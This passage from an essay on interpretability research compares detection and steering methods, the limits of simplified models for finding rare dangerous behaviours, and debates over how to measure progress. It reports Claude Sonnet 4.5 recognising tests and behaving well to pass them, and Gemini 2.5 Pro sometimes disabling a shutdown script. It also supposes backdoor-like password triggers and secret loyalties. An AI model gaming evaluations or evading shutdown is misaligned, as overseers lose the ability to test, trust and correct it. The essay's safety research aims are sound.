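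Another language model gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the request and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them gets 0 overall. The table gives average scores. Detection scores range from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for guessing, and steering scores range from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
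|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Linear probes were among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering. Using labelled examples to choose the autoencoder features made them much better at detection but no better at steering.

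A direction that detects a concept perfectly can also change something else when it is added to an activation. Suppose that an activation consists of two numbers. The concept adds to the first, and the length of the text adds equally to both. Subtracting the second number from the first gives the exact strength of the concept, so (1, −1) is a perfect direction for detecting it. But adding (1, −1) to the activation also lowers the second number, as if the text had become shorter. To change only the concept, one has to add (1, 0).

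Wu and colleagues blamed the autoencoders' poor results partly on their labels, which software had written. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this by matching features with tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on online forum posts. They used only tags that appeared on at least 50 posts and kept the 50 best matches. With these features, autoencoders steered the larger Gemma model about as well as LoRA, a common way of retraining a model by adding a small number of weights. Telling the model in words what to write about still worked better.

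The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. AxBench shows how a typical labelled feature performs, while Jørgensen and Hansen show what the best ones can do. An engineer who needs to control a particular concept may not find a feature for it among the best. But Jørgensen and Hansen's result is good evidence that some features have the effects their labels imply, particularly since the results hardly changed when they stopped selecting features for their influence on the output.

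Researchers can still use a crude intervention to answer an important question. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had fallen to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%.

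That was enough to show that the 0% could not be trusted. It doesn't show that the model would misbehave 8% of the time in ordinary use, because subtracting a direction can have side effects and the intervention only partly removed the model's recognition of tests.

### Ten cases in a million

Suppose that a simplified model gives the same output as the network on 99.9% of inputs, which is far better than the replacement models of language models achieve. It is still wrong about 1,000 inputs in a million. If the network does something dangerous on 10 of those million inputs, all 10 could be among the 1,000, and then nobody would see the behaviour in the simplified model. Even at 99.99% agreement, the simplified model would be wrong about 100 inputs, which could include all 10 dangerous ones.

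Simplified models may be especially likely to miss rare cases. An autoencoder is trained to reduce errors in copying its input, so omitting a feature that is active on 1% of tokens increases the training penalty 1,000 times as much as omitting an equally strong feature that is active on 10 tokens in a million. Jørgensen and Hansen also expect this kind of training to favour frequent topics. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue more generally that any short account of a network will lose its unusual cases, which are often where the risks lie.

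The alternative is to test the network itself, but random tests are inefficient. A thousand of them have only about a 1% chance of revealing a behaviour that occurs on 10 in a million inputs. An explanation can suggest what kind of input to try, and the table shows how much testing this could avoid.

| Inputs tested | Rate of the dangerous behaviour among them | Tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
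|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | 10 in a million | about 300,000 |
| A kind that makes up 1% of inputs and includes every dangerous one | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| A kind that makes up 0.1% of inputs and includes every dangerous one | 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| A kind that includes no dangerous ones | 0 | no number is enough |

A simplified model can be useful even when it fails on exactly the inputs that matter, because researchers can use its errors to choose which cases to examine. For example, they can run the network and the simplified model on a million inputs and read only the 1,000 cases in which the two disagree. If the network produces a dangerous output on any of the million inputs, either that case is among the 1,000 or the simplified model produces the same output.

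This works only if the sample contains dangerous inputs. If the behaviour depends on a password that nobody has guessed, the two models may agree on every input researchers try. Targeted tests can also find one cause and miss another. Suppose five of the 10 dangerous inputs concern a particular country and the other five concern something else. An auditor who suspects a secret loyalty may find and fix the first five, but she won't find the rest by testing inputs about that country.

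More tests don't help either if the network behaves differently during testing. Repeating the original tests on Sonnet 4.5 would have kept producing a rate of 0%. The researchers exposed the problem by changing the model's activations, which they did because they already suspected that it was recognizing tests.

A partial explanation is much better at revealing a dangerous behaviour than at ruling one out. Ruling one out requires a guarantee that covers every relevant input. Compact proofs give such guarantees for very small networks, but a proof that a network is at least 95% accurate still allows it to be wrong on up to 5% of inputs.

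### Should usefulness be the standard?

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and later decided that it had measured its progress badly. The team had tried to make the autoencoders reconstruct a network's activations more accurately, but nobody could say what a smaller error would allow people to do. The team now advises researchers to pick a task that stands in for a goal they care about and has a measurable result, and to try the simplest methods first.

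Researchers found that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they specified in the prompt that the shutdown did, the model always complied, so they did not need to look at its activations.

This approach is close to de Regt and Gijsbers's condition of effectiveness, and Google DeepMind's team also counts a correct prediction from a hypothesis as success at a task. But the team values some results that de Regt would not call understanding. A linear probe can be very useful to people who have no idea how it works, and the team describes the intervention on Sonnet 4.5 as more an application than an advance in understanding. The team also warns that success at a substitute task may not carry over to the real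 goal. For example, a lie detector might do well on a test by catching only models that write "I should lie now".

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), OpenAI researcher Leo Gao defends the older goal of fully understanding how networks work, though he admits it may be impossible. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, whereas a debugger, which lets the programmer inspect the program as it runs, can show at once that several assumptions were wrong. He also argues that people who don't know why a safety measure works won't know when it is about to stop working.

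This second argument is strong, and scientists who use simplified models likewise need to know where those models stop applying. Gao also cares whether people can follow an explanation. His group trained new networks with few connections and explained some of their behaviours using about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. The circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences with names has more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. But these are different networks, and explaining one that researchers designed to be simple may not help them explain an ordinary one.

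Gao thinks researchers should judge their progress by increasingly strict tests of whether an explanation matches the network, and says that every existing method scores zero on the strictest. A commenter on his article doubts that anyone could pass them. To answer even one question about a network with certainty, researchers would have to show that nothing hidden elsewhere in it could change the answer. Ruling out a rare behaviour requires showing the same thing, so Gao's standard is right for that purpose even if nobody can meet it, but it is much too strict for choosing the next experiment.

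Nanda has himself become doubtful, telling Wiblin in an interview that he saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. Hendrycks and Hiscott go further and argue that looking for detailed mechanisms is the wrong approach to such complex systems. They doubt that a paragraph could explain the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights fill terabytes. If one could, they suggest, a much simpler model could probably do the same job. This is close to Rudin's argument against surrogates.

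Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument counts against a short explanation of everything a network does, but not of one behaviour. They themselves point out that meteorologists don't follow every molecule in the atmosphere, and meteorologists still understand a good deal about storms. Hendrycks and Hiscott are also too dismissive when they say that the returns from interpretability have been roughly nonexistent. Christopher Potts, one of the researchers behind AxBench, replies in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that it has already improved several kinds of model. For example, researchers discovered attention heads that copy what followed a word earlier in the text, predicting "Sally" after "Aunt" if "Aunt Sally" has already appeared, and this led to better versions of a rival to the transformer.

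Hendrycks and Hiscott would prefer to start with patterns across many neurons that correspond to broad traits such as honesty. De Regt could accept this, because people can use a description at that level without knowing what each neuron does. But such a description needs the same tests as any other simplification, and the results so far are mixed. Linear artificial tomography, a method from this research, scored 0.127 for steering in AxBench, lower than sparse autoencoders, although AxBench mostly tests narrower concepts than honesty. In AuditBench, the auditor's success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3% when it was given a tool that steered models towards honesty.
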